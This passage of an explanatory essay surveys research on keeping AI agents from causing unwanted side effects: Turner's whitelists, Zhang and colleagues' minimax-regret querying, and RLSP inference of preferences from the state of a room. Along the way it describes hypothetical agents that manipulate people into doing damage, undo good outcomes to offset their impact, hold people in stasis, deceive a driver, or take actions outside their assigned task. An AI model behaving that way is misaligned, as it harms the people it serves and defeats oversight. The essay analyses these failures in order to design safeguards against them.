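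Two weeks after the original post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* proposed a way to penalize the agent only for its own effects. Turner found that this created the opposite problem, since an agent that isn't penalized for what people do can manipulate them into doing damage for it. One commenter also questioned whether penalizing the agent for people's reactions would lead to stasis, arguing that putting people in stasis is itself a large effect, so the penalty might instead encourage the agent not to influence them unduly. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating another bad incentive. Under a whitelist of object classes, a robot can lock a person in a room without penalty, because the person is still classified as a person.

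### Curing the patient and undoing the benefit

The bad incentive Turner had in mind is called offsetting. In a standard example from Victoria Krakovna, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase that was about to break. If its penalty depends on how far the world has moved from what would have happened otherwise, the agent may save the vase, collect the reward and then break the vase anyway. In a more alarming version, an agent cures cancer but kills as many people as it saved to keep its overall impact low.

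Turner listed offsetting among the problems that whitelisting avoids, and this is correct for the vase under the plain rule. Saving the vase doesn't change its class, so there is no penalty to cancel, and smashing it afterwards incurs a penalty of 1.8. Likewise, if the whitelist includes "sick to healthy" but not "healthy to dead", the agent can cure a patient without penalty but is penalized if it then kills the patient.

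A commenter was not convinced, because success also has long-term consequences, and listing all the important ones, such as longer life expectancy, seemed hard. Demski described a similar case, in which an agent cures a patient of a fatal disease and then kills the patient, who would otherwise cause many unlisted changes. Suppose the patient would break ten plates over the coming years. With λ at 2 and no discounting, the agent's penalty would be 20 for the plates but only 2 for the patient's death.

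Turner replied that the main issue was still clinginess. An agent that wasn't penalized for plates other people break would have no reason to harm the patient. He expected that a clingy agent would probably cure people's cancer and then hold them in stasis, which would incur a smaller penalty than killing them if a person in stasis still counts as healthy. Because the whitelist specifies the direction of each allowed change, the agent has no incentive to undo a cure simply because it was a change, but it may still act against the patient because of what the patient would do next.

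A shorter horizon would also remove this incentive, but Demski pointed out that an agent penalized only for immediate effects would not care if all the vases fell over and broke after it had finished. The follow-up discussion has a similar example, in which an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks a few steps later. If the agent is penalized only for the first change, the list has to exclude "vase near belt to vase on belt". In a vase factory, however, the belt may lead to the next stage of production, and the list should include the same change, so whoever writes the list needs to know where the belt goes.

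Quotas bring back a form of offsetting. If the robot catches a falling vase, it prevents one "vase to shards" change that would have happened without it. It can then smash a different vase on the way to the stove and stay within its quota.

### Tasks with too many effects to list

Making an omelette requires only a few permitted changes, but a commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* asked about instructions such as "make money" or "win this war", which can't be carried out without many side effects. An agent told to make money may make people happy, but only in acceptable ways. It may exploit certain quirks of the stock market but not hack a bank, and its product must not influence elections except through legitimate channels. The commenter argued that the agent needs a detailed model of the user's values to choose correctly, and that an agent with such a model can also use it for simple tasks,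 so it doesn't need a separate method for avoiding side effects.

A longer whitelist does not seem to answer this objection. An honest sale, a fraud and a theft can look the same when described as changes in objects, because in each case money moves from one account to another. If the list permits that transition, it permits all three, and if it doesn't, the agent can't sell anything.

Turner replied that a full model of the user's values would be the agent's ordinary goal, and an agent that pursued it perfectly would need no safeguards. But people may not know whether they have built such an agent. A limit on side effects would then reduce the damage from a mistake, particularly since extreme solutions tend to have large side effects. The commenter took this to mean that the limit was a backup, and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and other introductions had presented it as a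 primary safeguard. The limit is easier to defend as a backup, but treating it as one means giving up on telling the agent which effects of making money are acceptable.

Another participant tried to keep the more ambitious aim by looking at what causes each effect. If an agent builds a house for a homeless family, the family's better prospects result from having the house, so they are probably intended, but tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials does not, so it is probably unintended. For "make money", this participant proposed that the agent list the effects of its plan, check them against some scoring function, and confirm that they explain any other consequences of the plan. "Win this war" seemed too hard to formalize, but specific military objectives seemed more promising.

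The original commenter doubted that the scoring function could be anything less than a full account of what the user values. It would have to allow inventing and selling useful gadgets but rule out Ponzi schemes, gadgets that may catch fire and selling a biological weapon design to a terrorist. The participant answered that the function could be more cautious than an ordinary ranking of outcomes. For instance, people might not want an AI to cause a particular candidate either to win an election or to lose it. The participant also admitted to pushing most of the difficulty into another problem, translating the agent's model of the world into terms that people understand. Nobody in the exchange produced a scoring function that would allow the useful gadgets and rule out the Ponzi scheme.

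### Why Turner stopped measuring changes to the world

Even small tasks have effects that no whitelist would include. A contributor to the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019) pointed out that running a computer gives off heat, which moves air particles and alters future weather. The weather then affects when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. The contributor found it hard to see how an impact measure could work in the real world unless someone first chose how to represent the world.

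Turner had made such a choice when he picked object classes, and had patched it where it gave silly results, for example by suggesting that the whitelist include whatever happens to distant stars. By October 2019, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he had come to see such cases as evidence against the whole approach. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach is an enormous physical change, but it makes no difference to anyone.

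Turner also challenged readers to find cases in which changes in object identity give the wrong answer. Painting a vase red turns it into a red vase, which hardly matters. He listed losing one's keys, failing a crucial exam and being locked in a room as changes that matter a great deal. He also predicted that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what anything is made of, and argued that the sense of impact therefore can't depend on a particular way of dividing up the world.

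Under Turner's new definition, a change matters if it affects whether people can still get what they want. So losing the sourdough starter matters because the baker can no longer bake with it, whether or not the robot has a class for it. The wiped hard drive matters for a similar reason.

In another form of the "make money" objection, a commenter called riceissa argued that an agent would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out how much an action affects people, whereas changes in the state of the world seem easier to calculate. Without that understanding, the agent would either do nothing or make a lot of mistakes. Matthew Barnett replied that rough guesses about values might be good enough for limiting impact, even if they would be disastrous as a goal to maximize. Barnett cited a finding about the method Turner developed next, that an agent that preserved its ability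 to pursue a set of goals tended to remain able to pursue the correct goal, even when the set didn't include it.

John Wentworth raised another problem. People can be wrong about what they are able to get, so an agent could protect their estimates by deceiving them. Turner agreed and gave the example of a driver who is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. The agent distracts the driver because the realization would lower the driver's estimate. Turner concluded that the definition was not yet good enough to be an agent's objective, and said his later method tried to get around this by penalizing behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people.

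## Permissions for features of the world, and asking about the rest

Turner suggested that when one unlisted change was blocking many otherwise good plans, the agent could ask a person to add it to the whitelist. His post did not explain how the agent should choose its questions. At about the same time, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) developed a method for choosing them in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They thought users would find it unbearably tedious to answer questions about everything, so they looked for the few questions whose answers could improve the agent's plan the most.

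### Free, locked and unknown features

The method describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or where a box stands. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones, such as the condition of a vase the user has warned it about. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

In the omelette task, the eggs and the pan are free because the robot can't make an omelette without changing them. The vase is locked if the baker mentioned it. The jar of sourdough starter is unknown, so the robot has to leave it alone or ask. Each feature has its own restriction, so the vase stays protected after the robot has broken the eggs.

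These permissions apply to particular objects, whereas an entry on Turner's whitelist applies to a whole class. A designer could mark three eggs in a carton as free to change and the other nine as locked. However, a free feature may change in any direction. A robot allowed to clean a dirty floor is also allowed to dirty a clean one, and only its task reward discourages this. Zhang and colleagues mention narrower permissions, such as letting a box move only a short distance, but leave them out of the main method for simplicity.

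### Finding the best permitted plan

A policy is "safely optimal" if it earns the most reward of all the policies that never change a locked or unknown feature. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve routinely:

maximize the sum, over all states s and actions a, of x(s, a) × r(s, a)

subject to two constraints:

- for every state s′, the sum over a′ of x(s′, a′) = γ × the sum over s and a of x(s, a) × T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀)
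- x(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

The variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, discounted by a factor of γ for each step into the future. If the robot is certain to take action a in state s exactly once, 20 steps from now, x(s, a) is γ²⁰. The reward for taking that action in that state is r(s, a), so the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions is the policy's expected total discounted reward.

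The first constraint ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it arrives or starts there. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is the starting state s₀ and 0 otherwise. The second constraint keeps the robot out of every state with a forbidden change. In the resulting policy, the robot chooses each action in a state with a probability proportional to that action's x.

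Unlike a whitelist penalty, the second constraint holds however large the task reward is, and it has no weight λ for the designer to get wrong. But the best permitted plan may be very slow, or no permitted plan may exist.

### Which features are worth asking about

In the paper's main example, a robot in the corner of an office has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet, which would get dirty. The robot can also go through door 1, which is already open, get past some boxes and open door 2. It knows the layout but not whether the user minds a dirty carpet, an opened door or a moved box, which might contain something fragile. The three doors, three boxes and one carpet could each be free to change or locked, which gives 128 combinations.

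A feature is relevant if the robot's best plan would change it under at least one of these combinations. An algorithm called DomPolicies finds the relevant features. It first finds the best plan with nothing locked, which crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then locks the carpet and finds the best remaining plan, which moves box 1 and opens door 2, so they are relevant too. The algorithm keeps locking combinations of the features it has found until it has checked them all.

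| Unknown features assumed locked | Best plan | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| none | cross the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | move box 1, open door 2 | box 1, door 2 |
| carpet, box 1 | move box 2, open door 2 | box 2, door 2 |
| carpet, box 1, box 2 | walk around the boxes, open door 2 | door 2 |
| carpet, door 2 | no safe plan | – |

Box 3 and door 3 never appear in the last column, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. The four relevant features have 16 subsets, but the algorithm solves the linear program only for the five in the table. In seven of the 11 it skips, boxes or door 2 are locked but the carpet isn't. The plan that crosses the carpet changes nothing else, so it remains the best plan for all seven. In another, the carpet and box 2 are locked, and the best plan is the same as with only the carpet locked, because that plan doesn't touch box 2. In the last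 three, boxes are locked along with the carpet and door 2. No plan exists with the carpet and door 2 locked, and locking more features can't create one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every plan that could turn out to be best. Suppose the user has locked some features that the algorithm found and some that it didn't. The algorithm has already solved the case where only the first group is locked. Its plan for that case changes nothing in the second group, since otherwise the algorithm would have found those features, so the plan is still the best one when both groups are locked. The amount of computation saved varies. In one small example the algorithm has to solve half of the subsets, and in the worst case the work doubles with each additional relevant feature.

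### Choosing a single question

The 2018 paper mostly assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. That one question can cover at most k features. Zhang and colleagues' slides for the paper give the example "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?", where k is 2 and the user answers separately for each box.

The robot can't know in advance which question will help most, because that depends on the answers. It therefore considers how much reward each question could cost it in the worst case, compared with asking about k other features. Let c be the set of features that the user would allow it to change, and u(q, c) the value of its best permitted plan after it asks question q. The maximum regret of q is then

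MR(q) = the maximum, over all questions q′ and all sets c, of u(q′, c) − u(q, c)

and the robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. This is the minimax-regret question.

This kitchen example adapts one from the slides. Suppose the frying pan is behind the jar of starter. The fastest plan is to move the jar and later rest the hot pan on a clean tea towel. Moving the jar but sparing the towel takes one minute longer. If the robot isn't allowed to move the jar, it can reach the pan from the other side by moving the spice rack, which takes 10 minutes longer than the fastest plan. If it isn't allowed to touch any of these things, it has to fetch another pan from the cellar, which takes 20 minutes longer. The robot may ask about two features.

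| Question | Worst case | Delay after this question | Delay after the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jar and towel | only the rack is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| jar and rack | only the jar and towel are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| towel and rack | only the jar and towel are free | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot should ask about the jar and the rack, although its fastest plan uses the jar and the towel. A greedy method would ask about the features in the fastest plan and risk a trip to the cellar. But the minimax-regret choice doesn't depend on how likely each answer is, so the robot would waste half its question if the baker never lets anyone touch the spice rack.

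Checking every group of k features would be slow, so the algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one question and finds the plan behind its worst case. It adds to a pool the features that this plan changes, then repeats this with other questions from the pool until the pool stops growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question from the final pool is the best overall.

### When no plan is known to be safe

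Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considered a robot that starts without a safe plan. Standing still would satisfy the constraints on features, so they added a constraint to the linear program requiring the robot to reach its goal. The robot begins with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, then asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it has a plan that changes only free features, or when every plan would change at least one locked feature, in which case it tells the user that it can't do the task safely. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average.

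The paper illustrates this with three relevant features, which could be objects in a kitchen. Suppose every plan requires moving the jar and either the spice rack or the fruit bowl. The robot thinks the jar has a 0.5 chance of being free, and the rack and the bowl each have a 0.6 chance.

An obvious heuristic is to take the plan most likely to be allowed and ask about whichever of its features is most likely to be free. The robot would start with the rack. If the rack is free, asking about the jar settles the matter, for a total of two questions. If the rack is locked, the robot asks about the bowl. A locked bowl means that no plan is safe, again after two questions, while a free bowl means that it still has to ask about the jar. The average is

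0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 1.2 + 1.04 = 2.24 questions.

It is better to start with the jar. Half the time the jar is locked, and the robot can stop after one question because every plan needs it. Otherwise it asks about the rack, and only has to ask about the bowl if the rack is locked. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 questions.

To find good orders like this one, the robot keeps two lists. One contains the set of features that each plan changes, here {jar, rack} and {jar, bowl}. The other contains the smallest groups of features that would block every plan if they were all locked, here {jar} and {rack, bowl}. When the user says that a feature is locked, the robot crosses off every plan that changes it, and when the user says that a feature is free, the robot crosses off every blocking group that contains it. If the list of plans is empty,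 no plan is safe. If the list of blocking groups is empty, at least one plan is safe. Crossing off a whole list with as few features as possible is a set cover problem.

The robot scores a feature by the fraction of each list it expects to cross off. The jar is free with probability 0.5, which would remove one of the two blocking groups, and locked with probability 0.5, which would remove both plans. Its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. The rack and the bowl each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the jar first.

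This score can also lead the robot to ask a poor first question. If the jar has a 0.9 chance of being free and the rack and bowl only 0.1 each, the jar still scores higher, at 0.55 against 0.5, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the rack takes only 2.09, because there is just a 17% chance that any plan is safe, and asking about the rack first helps the robot find out sooner when none is. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a second heuristic, the inverse coverage ratio, which accounts for the chance that a safe plan exists when estimating how many questions will remain after each answer. It takes more computation, but with it the robot would start with the rack in this case.

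### Tests on grids of carpets

The 2018 experiments used a 6 × 6 grid with ten clean carpets in random places. The robot had to cross the grid to a switch, and it lost reward on squares without a carpet, so it preferred routes that dirtied the carpets. One route along the edge was always free of carpets. Over 1,500 trials, Zhang and colleagues compared MMRQ-k with an exhaustive search, a greedy method called Chain of Adversaries, asking random questions and asking nothing.

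MMRQ-k always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret, as the proof guarantees, and was much faster than the exhaustive search. The greedy method was faster still and did nearly as well for small k, but it fell behind as k grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When the question could cover nearly all the carpets, even a random choice worked well. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which each carpet had a fixed probability of being free. MMRQ-k did better than the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

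In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran 200 trials per setting in a 6 × 6 grid with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Both set-cover heuristics needed nearly as few questions as the best possible order, and fewer than the simpler heuristics. Of the two, the inverse coverage ratio came slightly closer to the best order. With 14 carpets, calculating the best order took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either set-cover heuristic. In a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, the inverse coverage ratio also came closest to an oracle that already knew all the answers.

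These results show that the algorithms choose good questions when the list of features is complete and the answers are true. Both conditions held by design, since the carpets were the only things the robot could damage and a program supplied the answers.

### Turner's comparison with his own design

Turner responded to a commenter who mentioned the 2018 paper on his post. He liked the guarantee that the agent obeys its list, but thought his own design had several advantages. His agent works out effects from changes in the classes of objects, while the paper's method requires someone to list every feature in advance. He asked how a robot outside a toy environment would decide whether a door was open, for example if it was slightly ajar. He also expected the number of features to grow very quickly in more complex environments.

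The objection about listing features seems right, although Turner's agent also needs someone to supply its classes. Turner preferred a penalty to an absolute ban. A penalty is useful when nobody is there to answer questions, but a baker at home would probably rather be asked about the jar than have the robot decide that two minutes were worth more than the jar.

He also doubted that the method would work where actions have uncertain results. The linear program includes probabilities, but as written it rules out any policy with even a tiny chance of a forbidden change, so a robot that occasionally stumbles might never be allowed past the vase. The 2020 paper suggests that a designer could instead limit how much time the robot is expected to spend in unsafe states.

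Turner wanted an agent that proposes additions to its whitelist to be indifferent to whether people approve them, so that it has no reason to manipulate anyone. But the robot in Zhang and colleagues' method does better when the answer to its question is yes. In their model it can't influence the answer, but an agent that words its own questions might be able to.

### Imperfect answers and missing features

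Yes-or-no permissions can't express every preference. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein pointed out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022) that if avoiding a rug makes a robot take ten times as long, the user may prefer to put up with some dirt. They also objected that the robot in the 2020 paper stops when side effects are unavoidable, although it could do the task and keep the damage small. Their alternative learns a penalty for side effects from feedback and lets the user set how much task performance the robot may give up to avoid them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) goes further, describing a robot that also varies the format of its questions, and reports fewer avoidable and unavoidable side effects in four simulated environments.

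Zhang and colleagues assume in both papers that the answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. Often this only makes the robot ask unnecessary questions. If the user has the same attitude to all the boxes, the robot could ask about just one, as the 2018 paper notes. But treating the answers as independent can also cause harm. A user might let the robot open either the interior or the exterior door as long as the other stays shut. A robot that records only that it may open each door may open both at once and let the cat out.

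People may also approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people set rules for a simulated office agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent later carried out 148 actions outside the assigned task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. Participants had nothing of their own to lose in the simulation, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own email. Even so, an agent can't assume that approval reflects what the person wanted.

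Language models have difficulty even choosing a relevant question, because nobody gives them a list of features. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models planning tasks in which a simulated person knew facts missing from the records. The researchers used minimax regret to measure how much each fact mattered to the plan. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered, only slightly more than the 32–41% they learned of similar-sounding facts that didn't. In 43% of replies to a wrong plan, real people rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it.

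The size of the feature list is another obstacle. In the seminar abstract *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) considered the 2018 method reasonably efficient but doubted that its reliance on human feedback would scale well. He also noted that it works only with discrete features and doesn't cover every kind of side effect.

The rule that protects unknown features applies only to features on the list. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its designers overlooked that effect. Without a feature for the rug's cleanliness, the linear program has no constraint to protect it, and the robot cannot ask about it. Asking about a related feature may not help. Suppose the list includes the position of the jar but not whether the starter inside is alive. The baker says that the robot may move the jar, and the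 robot puts it beside a hot burner. The starter dies, although the robot changed only what the baker said it could.

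## Inferring what people accept from the state they left behind

A robot that asks which effects are acceptable needs someone there to answer. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes that a robot can also learn this from the state of its environment, which takes up nobody's time. When a household robot starts work, people have usually lived in the house for years and arranged it to suit themselves, so its condition is evidence of what they want to keep and what they are willing to use up.

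People reason like this all the time. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. Even if they have never seen one, they will take care not to knock it down, because somebody obviously put a lot of effort into it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, review experiments in which people inferred what somebody had done, and why, from traces as slight as a pile of cookie crumbs. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children can also interpret a lack of traces, by considering how hard it would have been to hide them.

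*EgoAsk* (2026) describes methods that let household robots infer, from past and present arrangements of objects, how a user likes to organize their belongings. Shah and colleagues wanted to infer broader preferences, including which kinds of damage people mind. A general penalty for changing things can't distinguish damage people mind from damage they don't. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) points out that a robot with such a penalty, when asked for coffee, might buy a cup of it because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker.

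### Ten walks past a vase

A simplified example with two hypotheses shows how much an intact vase can reveal. Suppose the baker has walked past the vase ten times since putting it on the counter. If the baker didn't care about it, each walk would break it with probability 0.5. If the baker cared, each walk would break it with probability only 0.01. The chance that the vase survives all ten walks is

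- 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if the baker didn't care
- 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if the baker cared.

The vase is therefore about 926 times more likely to be intact if the baker cares about it than if the baker doesn't. Even if the robot initially put the chance that the baker cared at only 1%, it should now raise that to about 90%. It is even less plausible that the baker wanted the vase broken, since they would have broken it long ago.

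Now suppose the jar of starter is on a high shelf that none of the ten walks passes. It would be unbroken whether or not the baker cared about it, so the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing. The robot can learn from a state only if that state would look different had people's preferences been different. Lindner and Shah describe a room in which the carpets look the same whoever has walked on them, so the robot can't tell from their condition whether people mind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a carpet that is still pristine even though people could have crossed it instead of taking a paved path to the same place. People must have kept off that carpet on purpose, and the robot can reasonably do the same.

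### Shells in the bin

The same reasoning can show that an irreversible effect is acceptable. Suppose the carton held 12 eggs ten mornings ago and now holds six, and there are shells in the bin. A baker who wanted to keep the eggs whole might break one by accident on 1% of mornings, while a baker who was happy to use them might break one on half of all mornings. The chance of breaking exactly six eggs in ten mornings is about 0.21 for the second baker and about 2 in 10 billion for the first. This evidence favours the second baker by about a billion to 1, so the robot can infer that it may break eggs without anyone putting "whole egg to broken egg" on a whitelist. The vase stays protected because the evidence about it suggests that people want it intact.

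The robot can't tell as easily why the baker broke the eggs. Shah and colleagues designed a similar case with a battery-powered toy train. The robot sees that one of two batteries is gone and the train is running. It infers that people want the train to run, and so may use up the other battery to keep it going. But it also infers that people don't want batteries, because either preference would have led to nearly the same state.

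This confusion could do more harm with eggs. A robot can see from the running train what the battery was for, but the baker has eaten the omelettes and left only the shells. A robot that decided the baker liked broken eggs might break the other six for no reason. Even a robot that knew about omelettes could not tell from the carton whether the baker was saving those six for a cake.

### A person who usually chooses well

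Real preferences vary in strength, and a kitchen contains much more than a vase and some eggs. Shah and colleagues therefore replace the two hypotheses with a list of weights, which their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), tries to find. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, a designer describes each state by its features, such as the number of broken vases or the number of eggs left. The person's reward for a state s is

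r(s; θ) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

where f(s) is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. A weight of −2 on broken vases means that the person loses 2 at every step for each vase that is broken. A weight of zero means that the person doesn't mind. The robot knows f and has to work out θ.

To do so, it needs a model of how people with given weights behave. Nobody always makes the best choice, so RLSP assumes that better actions are more likely but not certain:

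π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) / the sum, over all actions a′, of exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) measures how good it is to take action a in state s. It is the reward for s plus the expected value V of the next state, where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. V is close to the largest Q when one action is clearly best. The algorithm calculates these values backwards from the moment the robot arrives.

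Suppose two routes across the kitchen are equally long, but one goes through the vase. If the baker doesn't care about the vase, both routes have the same Q and the baker takes each with probability 0.5. For the baker to take the route through the vase only 1% of the time, that route's Q has to be lower by about 4.6, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 99 and e^4.6 is about 99. The two probabilities in the ten-walks example therefore correspond to differences in Q of 0 and about 4.6.

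Psychologists and economists often use this model of choice, which they call Boltzmann-rational. Jeon and colleagues add a number β that multiplies the rewards in the exponent. When β is very large, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is zero, the person chooses at random. They also show that the model describes someone who settles for a choice that is within some margin of the best one on average. RLSP has no separate β because doubling it would have the same effect as doubling every weight. The robot therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

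### Adding up the possible pasts

The robot didn't see what the baker did. It sees only the state s₀ in which it starts work, and has to consider every past that could have led there. If the baker had been acting for N steps, the probability of s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all pasts that end in s₀, of p(s₋N) × the product, from t = −N to −1, of π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A past is a sequence of states and actions, starting with state s₋N. The first factor, p(s₋N), is the probability of starting in that state. For each step, π is the probability that a person with weights θ would take that action, and T is the probability that the action would lead to the next state. Only π depends on θ, so the robot learns about preferences only from how people with different preferences would have acted.

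Choosing between two routes on each of ten walks gives 1,024 possible pasts, and the vase is intact at the end of only one. A baker who didn't care about the vase would follow that one with probability 1/1,024, the 0.001 calculated earlier, while one who cared would follow it with probability 0.90. The jar on the high shelf is intact at the end of all 1,024, so its condition has probability 1 whatever weight the baker gives it.

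Listing every possible past soon becomes impractical. With four actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a trillion sequences of actions. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming. It works forwards one step at a time and merges all the pasts that reach the same state at the same step, so it only keeps running totals for each state. This is quick on a small grid but impossible in a real kitchen, which has too many states for any computer to list.

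### Adjusting the weights

RLSP then looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable. It starts with a guess and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that increases the logarithm of p(s₀ | θ) fastest. This direction is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over all pasts that end in s₀, of p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ)

The last factor is the change in the weights that would make a particular past more likely. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from a record of their behaviour, approximated this factor. The approximation was not accurate enough for RLSP, so Shah and colleagues derived the factor exactly. RLSP has no record of behaviour, so it treats each possible past as if it were such a record and averages the results. The factor p(past | s₀, θ) gives more influence to pasts that are more plausible under the current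 weights.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, offer a more intuitive way to read this formula. The gradient moves the weights towards what the person must have done and away from what a person with the current weights would do. When every action has a certain result, it equals

the average feature totals over pasts that end in s₀ − the average feature totals when a simulated person with weights θ starts from the same points

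where a feature total is the sum of that feature over all the steps. If results depend on chance, the exact gradient in RLSP has another term, so that the person doesn't get credit or blame for luck.

For example, suppose the robot begins with a weight of zero on broken vases. A broken vase stays broken, so the intact vase was never broken and the first total is 0. A simulated baker with a weight of zero usually breaks the vase within a walk or two, so the second total averages about 9.0 over the ten steps. The gradient is therefore −9.0. If the algorithm moves the weight by a tenth of the gradient, the weight goes from 0 to −0.9. The next simulated baker takes more care, so the difference between the two totals shrinks.

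In this example it never quite reaches zero. However strongly the robot believes that the baker cares, a slightly stronger belief would make the intact vase slightly more probable, so the weight would keep falling for ever. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior, an initial assumption about which weights are plausible. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls every weight back towards zero. The algorithm stops where this pull balances the downward pull from the evidence of the intact vase.

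Both of the jar's totals are zero, so the gradient never moves its weight and the prior keeps it at zero, which is also the weight of something people don't mind losing. The robot therefore acts as if the baker had no objection to breaking the jar, even though it has no evidence either way. A robot using Zhang and colleagues' method would leave the jar alone or ask.

A robot could avoid this mistake by keeping track of its uncertainty. Shah and colleagues describe a version that samples many plausible lists of weights instead of finding a single best one. The sampled weights for the vase would nearly all be negative, while those for the jar would spread widely on both sides of zero. The robot could then be cautious about the jar or ask the baker. In their first experiments, sampling was slower and noisier than RLSP, and they averaged the samples into a single list, which removes the information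 about how uncertain each weight is.

### Combining the inferred reward with the task

The inferred weights don't include the robot's own task, so Shah and colleagues add the two together:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ × θ_spec

Alice is the person who lived there before the robot arrived. θ_Alice contains the inferred weights, θ_spec contains the weights of the reward specified for the task, and λ sets how much the task counts. Raising λ makes the robot less careful here, because λ multiplies the task reward. It had the opposite effect in Turner's whitelist formula, where it multiplied the penalty.

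Suppose that breaking the vase would reduce the robot's inferred reward by a total of 2, and that the shortcut through it adds 1 to the task reward. The robot walks around the vase if λ is below 2 and through it if λ is above 2. Breaking the eggs doesn't lower the inferred reward if the robot has inferred that people don't mind. Because the vase has its own weight, breaking it still reduces the reward by 2 after the eggs are broken. The sum can therefore handle the omelette problem, which the reversibility reward could not, provided that the inference was right and λ is in a suitable range.

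However, the two rewards often conflict. The inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are, while people give a robot a task because they want something changed. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess makes it hard to infer how clean Bob would like the room to be, and if he asks the robot to tidy up, the inferred reward may conflict with his request.

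The inferred reward can also include tasks that the person was doing. A robot that sees a basket of apples beside an apple tree can infer that somebody wants apples picked. Shah and colleagues are not sure that inferring such tasks is desirable, because the robot might pick apples when somebody has asked it to do something else.

Shah and colleagues suggest splitting θ_Alice into the person's current task and the conditions the person wants to preserve throughout, such as keeping vases intact. The robot would then add only the second part to its own task. One could separate the two parts by modeling several people who have different errands but all want the vase left alone. The preferences these people share would be a better guide to what the robot should avoid. Shah and colleagues leave this for future work, along with having the robot point out conflicts and ask.

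Another method puts the task reward into the prior, so that the robot starts by assuming that the person's weights are close to those of the task. Shah and colleagues point out that this assumption is predictably wrong, because if Alice's preferences had matched the task reward, the room would probably already be in the state it rewards. In their comparison, this method worked about as well as adding the two rewards, though it looks more principled.

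### Why doing nothing looks safe

Many proposals for limiting side effects compare what an agent does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Shah and colleagues offer a reason why inaction is an appealing default. If people have arranged a kitchen as they like it, most changes will make it worse, and a robot that does nothing leaves their work intact. This supports the idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that side effects are probably bad on average.

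RLSP reproduces this preference without anyone building it in. It chooses reward weights that explain why someone would have ended up in the observed state, so that state usually gets a very high reward. A robot that pursued only the inferred reward would often do nothing.

The explanation also helps show when inaction is a mistake. Some things people care about need regular attention. The toy train stops if nobody replaces its battery, and the starter dies if nobody feeds it. Doing nothing would undo people's work, so the inferred reward can favour acting. Inaction is also a poor default when people haven't had a chance to put things right. If a pipe burst in the kitchen an hour ago, the water on the floor isn't evidence that the baker wants it there.

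### What the robot has to know already

RLSP can learn from a single observation because it assumes the robot already knows a great deal. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic and made them to show that the idea could work at all.

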